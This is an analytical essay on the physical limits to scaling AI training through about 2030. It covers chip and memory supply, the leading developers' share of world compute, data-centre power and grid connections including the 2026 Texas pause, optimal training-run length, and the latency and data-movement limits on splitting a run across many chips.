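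The industry's history makes a glut plausible. When prices rise, memory makers build factories, but by the time these open, there is often too much capacity. Such cycles have reduced the number of significant producers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. The survivors are cautious and cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory. TSMC also invested less in those years than in 2022, despite the boom that followed ChatGPT.

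Chipmakers also have reason to doubt that their orders reflect real demand. During the shortage that followed the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers expanded too much as a result. In November 2025 Wei said demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce, but some of those orders could be duplicates too.

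### Why the stock grows faster than sales

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production and developers rushed to buy it, the rate was about sixfold. The total stock of chips tripled in 2025.

The two rates differ because the stock is the sum of all past sales. After a year of very rapid sales growth, most of the stock is new, so another year of sales multiplies the stock by a larger factor than sales grew by. If sales then keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth gradually falls to that rate.

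According to Epoch AI's figures, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Sales in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024. The last three rows of the table assume that sales grow 2.5-fold a year after 2025 and that owners retire no chips.

| Year | Sold during the year (millions of H100-equivalents) | Total sold by year end (millions) | Growth of the total |
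|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 (projected) | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |

The slowdown already seems to have begun. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

Sales growth comes from both more chips and better ones. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power implies that the number of chips grows by a little over 50% a year. Packaging capacity should grow at a similar rate, with average capacity in 2026 about 1.6 times that in 2025. The match may be partly luck, because newer chips come in larger packages and TSMC can fit fewer of them on each wafer.

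### The market-share argument

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the leading developers can't outgrow the world's supply of chips for much longer. His argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.
2. Their computing power grows about fourfold a year.
3. The world's total grows about threefold.
4. They can therefore keep up this pace only while their share rises, and it can't rise above 100%.

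You illustrates this with a starting share of 20%. Each year the developers' compute quadruples while the world's triples, so their share grows by a factor of 4/3. After t years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

This share doubles to 40% after 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8 years, in late 2030. From then on, the developers' compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. You estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry's annual spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

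He doesn't expect AI progress to stall when this happens. Even if chip sales stopped growing after 2026, the stock of chips would still increase by about 60% in 2027, and developers would keep finding ways to train better models with the compute they had.

### How much room is left?

The starting share is uncertain mainly because some of the chips that designers have sold aren't in use yet. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 15% of all chips sold, but 18% of those in use if installation takes three months, and 24% if it takes six. If cloud companies installed every chip at once, the stock in use would grow by an extra quarter or so, but only once.

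Who counts as a leading developer also matters. The five largest had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the working total. When one of the five rents chips to another, as SpaceX did with its Colossus 1 data centre, their combined share stays the same.

The table shows how long the developers would take to reach 80% if their compute kept growing fourfold a year.

| Developers | Share at the end of 2025 | Growth of world supply | Years to reach 80% |
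|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15% | 3× | 5.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 24% | 3× | 4.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| Five largest | 38% | 3× | 2.6 |
| Five largest | 38% | 2.5× | 1.6 |

The growth of world supply matters more than the starting share. If supply grew threefold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 80% of it in late 2030. But based on the latest sales figures, supply should grow more slowly from now on, and they would reach 80% at the end of 2028. The five largest developers together would reach that share in mid-2027, which suggests that they can't all keep growing fourfold a year.

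Even 80% may be out of reach. Other companies have long-term contracts for much of the remaining compute, and You warns that taking it from them could be difficult and expensive. Google and Meta also need many of their own chips to run advertising and recommend posts.

The developers' growth might slow before chip production limits it. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. With chips becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

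### Could supply speed up?

TSMC is trying to expand. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) quotes Wei as saying in October that the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect it to invest $75 billion or more in 2027. *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports that TSMC also expects to more than double its annual output of 2 nm wafers in 2027. But 2 nm wafers were only 8% of its wafer sales in the third quarter of 2026, so the effect on total output will be modest at first.

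Most of the new capacity will not help before 2028. A fab, or chip factory, takes two to four years to build. TSMC's second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3 nm fab in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. Customers had booked all the output of a fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

Packaging is easier to expand, and TSMC now has more competition in it. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel is preparing to increase production of a rival technology, EMIB-T, for customers' 2027 products. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, hinted that TSMC would back up those customers if Intel couldn't deliver enough. But extra packaging capacity is of little use without memory and logic dies to package.

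Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power that designers had sold by the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful TPU model.

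Broadcom's AI chip revenue was 3.2 times as high as a year earlier, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, thinks it could double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That would be fast growth, but slower than in 2026. Broadcom competes with Nvidia for the same wafers and memory, so part of its growth may come at Nvidia's expense.

The sales figures don't show any acceleration. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Supply probably won't grow much faster than 2.5-fold a year before 2028, and the memory shortage could keep growth below that rate.

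### Could a training run grow faster than the fleet?

You's argument limits a developer's total compute, not its largest training run, which can still grow faster by taking up more of the fleet.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Completing it in 100 days, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would take about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or just under 3% of the projected world total. If chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, that share would double annually, reaching about 11% at the end of 2028 and 21% a year later.

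A developer with 40% of the world's chips would then need half of them for a single run, while also wanting chips for experiments and customers. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve the number of chips needed and postpone this by about a year. If world supply only doubled each year, the run would instead need over 40% of that supply by the end of 2029. A chip shortage could therefore slow the growth of the largest runs around the end of the decade, even if developers put training ahead of other uses.

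### Epoch AI's 2024 ceiling

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would limit a single training run to a median of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would take about 100 million H100-equivalents. It assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, constrained mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that a developer would use about 80% of its chips for training.

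Production has so far grown within that range, at a little over 50% a year. The study also correctly identified HBM as a concern, but it didn't predict a shortage of logic wafers. It estimated that AI chips would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity in 2024 and that wafers were unlikely to be the main constraint. As an upper bound, it calculated that the ceiling would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP if TSMC made only AI chips on its advanced lines until 2030.

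The run that Epoch AI considered feasible overall, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, needs about 20 million H100-equivalents, which looks achievable even if chip sales stop growing. If designers keep selling 33 million H100-equivalents a year, as projected for 2026, the total will reach about 187 million by the end of 2030, ignoring retirements, and a developer with a fifth of them would have 37 million. Reaching the median chip ceiling is harder. A developer with 20% of the world's chips, and 80% of its own in training, would need the world total to be about 625 million, so the stock would have to grow about 1.85-fold a year from the end of 2026.

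## Can power and data centres be built in time?

The largest data centre of late 2026 has roughly enough computing power to keep a training run on the fivefold trend, and a much larger one is unlikely to open until late 2027. Companies have been building gigawatt sites in about two years, faster than some researchers expected. But by one forecast, the largest training run of 2030 will need more power than any single site known to be under construction would supply.

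### How much power a run needs

A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The power a training run needs depends on its compute, how quickly the developer wants to finish and how efficient the chips are:

power = training compute ÷ (time × utilisation × peak FLOP per joule)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that the trend implies for December 2026, would need about 2.5 GW to finish in 100 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. This is based on Epoch AI's estimate that an H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, which gives 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule (one watt for one second) with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips, 8-bit numbers and a longer run would each reduce the power needed, if utilisation stays the same.

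| Chips and number format | Length of run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 100 days | 2.5 GW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 100 days | 1.4 GW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 100 days | 0.7 GW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 200 days | 0.4 GW |

Power grows more slowly than training compute when runs get longer and chips become more efficient. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gives an example. If each year compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, then power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40), or about 2.3, a year. The measured growth since 2018 is a factor of 2.2 a year.

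For its forecast, EPRI assumes that compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year. It expects efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year, where the higher figure allows for a switch to 8-bit numbers. It also expects the length of runs to grow by only 10–20% a year, because many already take over 100 days and developers are in a hurry to release models. Power would then grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

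Early evidence fits the forecast. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s, the run needed about 290 MW, including cooling. The forecast implies 220–290 MW for early 2026, when training seems to have begun.

The range for 2030 is less reliable. EPRI didn't model whether anyone could supply that much power, and it warns that developers who can't make training runs much longer may accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters. But if compute grew fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's headline trend, power would grow about threefold a year under the middle values of EPRI's other assumptions, slightly above the top of EPRI's range.

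Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, reached a similar figure by studying supercomputers instead of models. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running. The speed of these machines grew 2.5-fold a year, half from more chips and half from faster ones. Each year, their power needs doubled and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold.

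If those trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Pilz and colleagues thought that developers could probably get the chips and the money, but were more doubtful about the power, because no existing industrial site uses nearly that much. Aluminium smelters, which are among the factories that use the most power, need up to about 1 GW.

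The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the largest machines are the least likely to be missing. Growth in the machines' speed is well below the fivefold growth in training compute, so longer runs and lower precision must have made up much of the difference. Epoch AI considers a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. At 40% utilisation, the 2030 machine would take about 290 days to perform it with 16-bit numbers, or about 145 days with 8-bit numbers.

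### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table gives its estimates for the five with the most computing power, and the amount of training compute each could supply in 100 days with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The power figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add 20–50%.

| Site | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) |
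|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Memphis) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

Colossus 2 could therefore complete the training run that the fivefold trend implies for December 2026, but only if SpaceXAI used the whole site for it. That is unlikely because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site.

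The figure for Colossus 2 is also new and uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, lists the site at only 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. With the same chips, that much power would support about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the number Epoch AI had projected for July, so the ranking probably predates an expansion. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

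Since August 2024 the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The trend is based on only ten observations, and when the researchers varied the data to allow for errors, they got anything from 2.3 to 5.1. Colossus 2 is close to the trend line, but then there is a gap. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027:

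| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI describes the last two as a return to trend. However, the extended trend line reaches about 5.3 million in January 2028, which would put Hyperion near the bottom of the likely range. Hyperion should have 2.5 times the computing power that Colossus 2 has now but need only about 30% more electrical power, because the estimate assumes much more efficient chips.

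Developers could stay on the fivefold trend during the gap. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, enough for the trend until about May 2027. A 200-day run there would be enough until October. Even at Hyperion, a 100-day run starting in January 2028 would perform only 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 8-bit numbers, which would be about four months behind the trend when the run finished. To keep up, a developer would have to train for longer or across several sites.

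All this depends on the builders keeping to schedule, and their record in 2026 was mixed. Abilene reached a million H100-equivalents in November, as Epoch AI had projected. Prometheus was supposed to reach a million in October but had 770,000 in Epoch AI's latest figures. QTS Cedar Rapids was supposed to have almost a million by mid-November but doesn't appear among the five largest data centres. Hyperion has the furthest to go. Epoch AI's schedule shows nothing running there in December 2026, so it would have to reach full capacity in 13 months, though Colossus 2 went from nothing to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in roughly ten.

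### Will longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly, even without shortages, because investors don't know how much a vastly larger computer would earn. They are therefore unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will pay for a tenfold expansion, wait to see how much the resulting models earn, then decide whether to pay for the next.

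A small developer can rent chips within days, but one that wants far more has to wait for somebody to build a data centre, then a power station, then a chip factory. Each of these steps takes longer than the one before.

| What the developer needs | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
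| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

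The length of the delay depends on how it is counted. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would delay the trillion-dollar cluster only until late 2032. Epoch AI apparently gets 2035 by letting the delays accumulate from one step to the next. It was also unsure how large the effect is, and when it discussed that uncertainty, it gave its estimate as eight months per step rather than a year.

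This argument, like the market-share argument about chips, applies more to a developer's total compute than to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought the compute used in the largest run could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years.

Later evidence on construction is more encouraging. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the build time for a gigawatt site at 2.1 years, near the bottom of the 2–3 years in the table. Individual sites range from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Hyperion, the 2025 argument's example of a slow project, was due in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it two years earlier.

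Build time and lead time are different measures, however. Epoch AI measures build time from the start of land clearing or construction until the whole site can draw 1 GW, including power for cooling. Lead time in the 2025 argument runs from planning a project to releasing the model, so it also includes finding a site, arranging the money and several months of training. A two-year build could easily mean a three-year lead time.

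Investment has not slowed so far. OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025, and its compute spending was on course to triple in 2026. One reason is that companies start new projects before earlier ones have paid off. Epoch AI's records for the Hyperion and Colossus 2 data centres begin in December 2024 and February 2025, before or around the time xAI released Grok 3, the first model trained on its original 100,000-chip cluster. Nobody could have known by then how much a cluster of that size would earn.

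If projects overlap like this, a long lead time delays each site without slowing the growth from one site to the next. Growth slows only if lead times keep getting longer, or if investors become unwilling to commit before they see results. Investors are more likely to hold back when each project costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2025 argument predicted the largest delays at that scale, so it could still turn out to be right.

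### Getting connected

The United States as a whole has plenty of electricity for AI in the next few years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20–30 GW by late 2027. The top of that range is about 5% of the country's current average generation, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

The difficulty is delivering a gigawatt to one place. xAI's first Memphis cluster needed only about 150 MW at first, and that was 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Before a grid operator connects a large site, it has to study whether the nearby lines, substations and power stations can carry the load, and it often has to build more. Applications queue when they arrive faster than the operator can study them.

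Joining the queue for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, so developers can apply in several places and build in only one. For example, Texas asked most large projects for $50,000 of security per megawatt in 2026, or $50 million for a gigawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). The computing hardware for a gigawatt would cost about $23 billion at the same cost per megawatt as xAI's first cluster, which was $7 billion for 300 MW.

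Companies look for places with spare power. They are building more data centres in Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, which have had few until now. EPRI takes this as a sign that builders of training sites care most about power and land.

Developers can also generate electricity on site, usually by burning gas. xAI ran its first Memphis site partly on gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection. On-site power can cost more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $530 million. The $23 billion of hardware, spread over five years, costs $4.7 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 10%, which is much cheaper than leaving the chips idle.

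On-site power moves the bottleneck to equipment. Gas plants need turbines, and nearly every large site needs transformers to step the voltage down from the power line. A few manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a buyer can wait years. Epoch AI noted in its 2024 study that the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build.

Batteries can make a grid connection easier to get, although they don't generate power. A site with enough of them could stop drawing from the grid for a few hours when demand peaks, so the grid operator wouldn't need as much spare capacity. They also smooth the sudden swings in load when thousands of chips pause together. xAI installed Tesla batteries in Memphis. EPRI suggests that grid planners should account for storage, on-site generation and the possibility of slowing some AI work at busy times.

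Some utilities object to data centres buying power directly from plants. Amazon contracted to take up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid the shared costs of the grid. Residents object to data centres' noise, air pollution and water use, and to the risk of higher bills.

### The pause in Texas

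In 2026 opposition of this kind halted approvals across most of Texas, where Epoch AI tracks 15 large AI sites, more than in any other state. By August more than 1,800 projects were waiting to join the main grid, with requests totalling 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

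On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect and a halt to new approvals until the audit was complete. The auditors would examine each project's finances, ownership, power and water use, and effects on its neighbours. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large users. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on.

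National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that the order might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. But on 21 September Abbott closed part of that gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air-pollution permits that gas generators need.

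Only the second pause is known to have ended. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, after ERCOT finished collecting information about the projects' effects on communities. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that, as of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. It corrects some news reports that took the resumption of permits to mean Texas had unfrozen all 1,800 projects. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

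The audit also suggests that much of the queue may never be built. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66 GW, in the top tier for Batch Zero and another 158, totalling 128 GW, in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW. The top tier alone would still add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of Texas's record.

The pause doesn't seem to have delayed the largest Texan training site. By Epoch AI's estimates, Stargate Abilene doubled its computing power between May and November, perhaps because it already had the approvals it needed. Projects that had not yet secured a connection may have to wait longer. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she promised in her campaign to keep approvals on hold until the legislature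 passes new rules for data centres.

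## How long and how large can a single training run be?

Even with unlimited chips and power, a developer couldn't make a training run as large as it liked. If the run lasts too long, rivals that start later with better chips and methods will overtake the developer. If the run uses too many chips at once, the chips sit idle much of the time, waiting for data. Both problems could begin to slow the growth of the largest runs from about 2027, but neither would stop it abruptly.

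### Why waiting can beat starting early

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts now, it can train for longer. If it waits, the same money buys faster chips, and researchers will have found better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a simple model. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends at the deadline provides effective compute proportional to

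L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, L, while the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. Their product is highest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI has updated the inputs, with algorithms improving threefold a year and chips offering 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. The best length would be under six months if they improved sixfold a year, and about a year if they improved twofold.

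The peak is quite flat, as the formula shows for other lengths:

| Length of run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer that stops after six months therefore gives up little and can release its model sooner.

The result also depends on which improvements the model includes. Sevilla and colleagues found a best run length of 3.6 years when they included only better chips. Adding their 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress cut this to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets cut it to 6.5 months, because a developer that waits also has more to spend. Epoch AI's newer figure leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that developers can add chips during a run. A case added in May 2026 allows for chips being added during a run but assumes the training method stays fixed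 from the start. It gives 10.2 months with the 2022 growth rates.

Developers probably don't choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch AI, compared the model with 95 past runs. On average, the runs used GPUs that were 2.5 years old. New chips come out only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often gains nothing, and a developer can use its chips for something else once the run ends. Even so, the longest run lasted six months, which exceeded the limit in only the strictest version of the model (5.4 months). In a reply, an Epoch AI staff member agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year.

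### What happens when runs stop getting longer

If frontier runs keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach 8.6 months in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-6 Astra seems close to the trend. Its pre-training apparently took about six months, and the trend gives nearly seven for a model released in September 2026.

If training runs stopped getting longer in May 2027 and growth in compute fell from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be about 3.4 times smaller than if the fivefold trend had continued. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come about half a year later than the spring of 2029, when the fivefold trend reaches that size. The slowdown would be larger on Epoch AI's figures for the ten largest models since 2018, from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year, because their runs lengthened faster.

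Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the number of chips in a frontier run, which has grown about 1.7-fold a year, would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year.

### How developers split a run across chips

A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 40,000 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4's training. Developers therefore divide the work among many thousands of chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate how to change each parameter (the gradient), and update the model once. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide a step among chips.

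In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then add their gradients together, so every copy makes the same update. They communicate only once per step, but each copy must receive about two numbers for every parameter.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a layer. Each chip holds a block of the layer's parameters and computes part of the result, and the chips combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications. Because the chips communicate so often, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join them.

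Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers of the model, like stations on an assembly line. If the whole batch moved through eight stages together, each chip would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Developers cut the batch into smaller pieces so the first chip can start on the next piece while the second works on the previous one. With 32 pieces, the idle time falls to 18%. A newer schedule can eliminate it by postponing part of the backward pass.

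Expert parallelism, which applies to mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips. At every layer, the network sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and back.

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting work across GPUs. The Falcon 180B training run divided the batch 64 ways, the layers eight ways and the calculations within each layer eight ways, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. This takes less communication than splitting everything one way, because the number of GPUs is the product of the three numbers, whereas the total communication is roughly the sum of what each split needs.

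Spreading the work over more chips leaves each chip with a smaller piece, however the developer divides it. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four, so a chip with small enough pieces spends most of its time waiting for memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs matrices with sides of about 900 to stay busy.

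### Why batches can't keep growing

Larger batches would give each chip more to do per step. But a gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, like an opinion poll. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate, but beyond a certain size, more text barely changes it.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula in which a batch of b tokens achieves a fraction 1/(1 + b₀/b) of the greatest improvement that one step can make, where b₀ is called the critical batch size. When the batch is a tenth of b₀, doubling it makes each step 1.8 times as useful, which is almost enough to justify the doubled compute. Doubling makes each step only 1.33 times as useful when the batch equals b₀, and 1.05 times as useful when it is ten times b₀.

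Better models can use larger batches, because their remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Ten times the compute then allows batches about 1.5 times as large. But a compute-optimal run with that much compute trains on 3.2 times as many tokens, so it needs more than twice as many steps. If the run can't last longer, the chips have to finish each step in less than half the time.

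### The minimum time for a step

Chips can't shorten a step indefinitely, because the data still has to pass through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards.

In Epoch AI's worked example, a model has 120 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in each direction. Every multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, about half of it to run even a tiny calculation on the chip and the rest to communicate with other chips. One step then takes at least

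4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on 7.3 quadrillion tokens, enough for about 365 trillion parameters at 20 tokens each. Using C ≈ 6ND, this run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall, because adding chips would not allow a larger run in the same time. Today's runs are far below it. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's could take 0.8 seconds per step, about 180 times the minimum, and still finish in three months.

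Efficiency starts to fall much earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to split a run across a cluster. They defined the end of efficient scaling as the point where chips fall below 80% of the utilisation that one chip can sustain alone. For three-month runs on H100s, that point is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse ones. A developer can exceed these levels by adding chips, but each chip then does less useful computation.

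The fivefold trend reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the autumn of 2027. Efficiency need not fall then, because frontier runs already seem to last longer than three months. In the paper's formulas, both limits rise with the square of the run's length, so a nine-month run could stay efficient up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is another reason an end to longer runs would matter.

Both limits also depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think their formulas could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. If batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have reached, worked as well as batches of 4 million, both limits would rise more than 200-fold. Training on more tokens per parameter lowers the limits because it adds steps. At 240 tokens per active parameter, Nesov's estimate for very sparse models, the latency wall would be twelve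 times lower.

### Could better hardware or methods raise the limits?

Faster connections would help, particularly if delays fell as well. The simulation gives these limits for dense models:

| Cluster of H100s | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| As sold in 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |

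Nvidia has since made part of this improvement, with racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of eight. Delays are harder to reduce. Epoch AI finds that they have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware measure, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut may be the most that anything like current technology can achieve.

Better training methods could raise the limit further. One study published just before Epoch AI's article found that the best batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. If that is right, training stays efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even more favourable result from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would raise the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, but the pair found little research on how much this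 would reduce performance. Training on fewer tokens would reduce the number of steps but produce a worse model for the same compute.

I don't expect the latency wall to matter this decade. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Training at several sites

No known site is likely to have enough power for the largest training run of 2030, so developers may have to spread it over several sites. Data parallelism suits this well because each site can keep a full copy of the model, handle the frequent communication internally, and exchange gradients with the other sites once per step.

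The distance between data centres is a small problem. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre joining the main American data centres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and the sites need two trips to combine their gradients, or 110 milliseconds per update. In 300 days they could make 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

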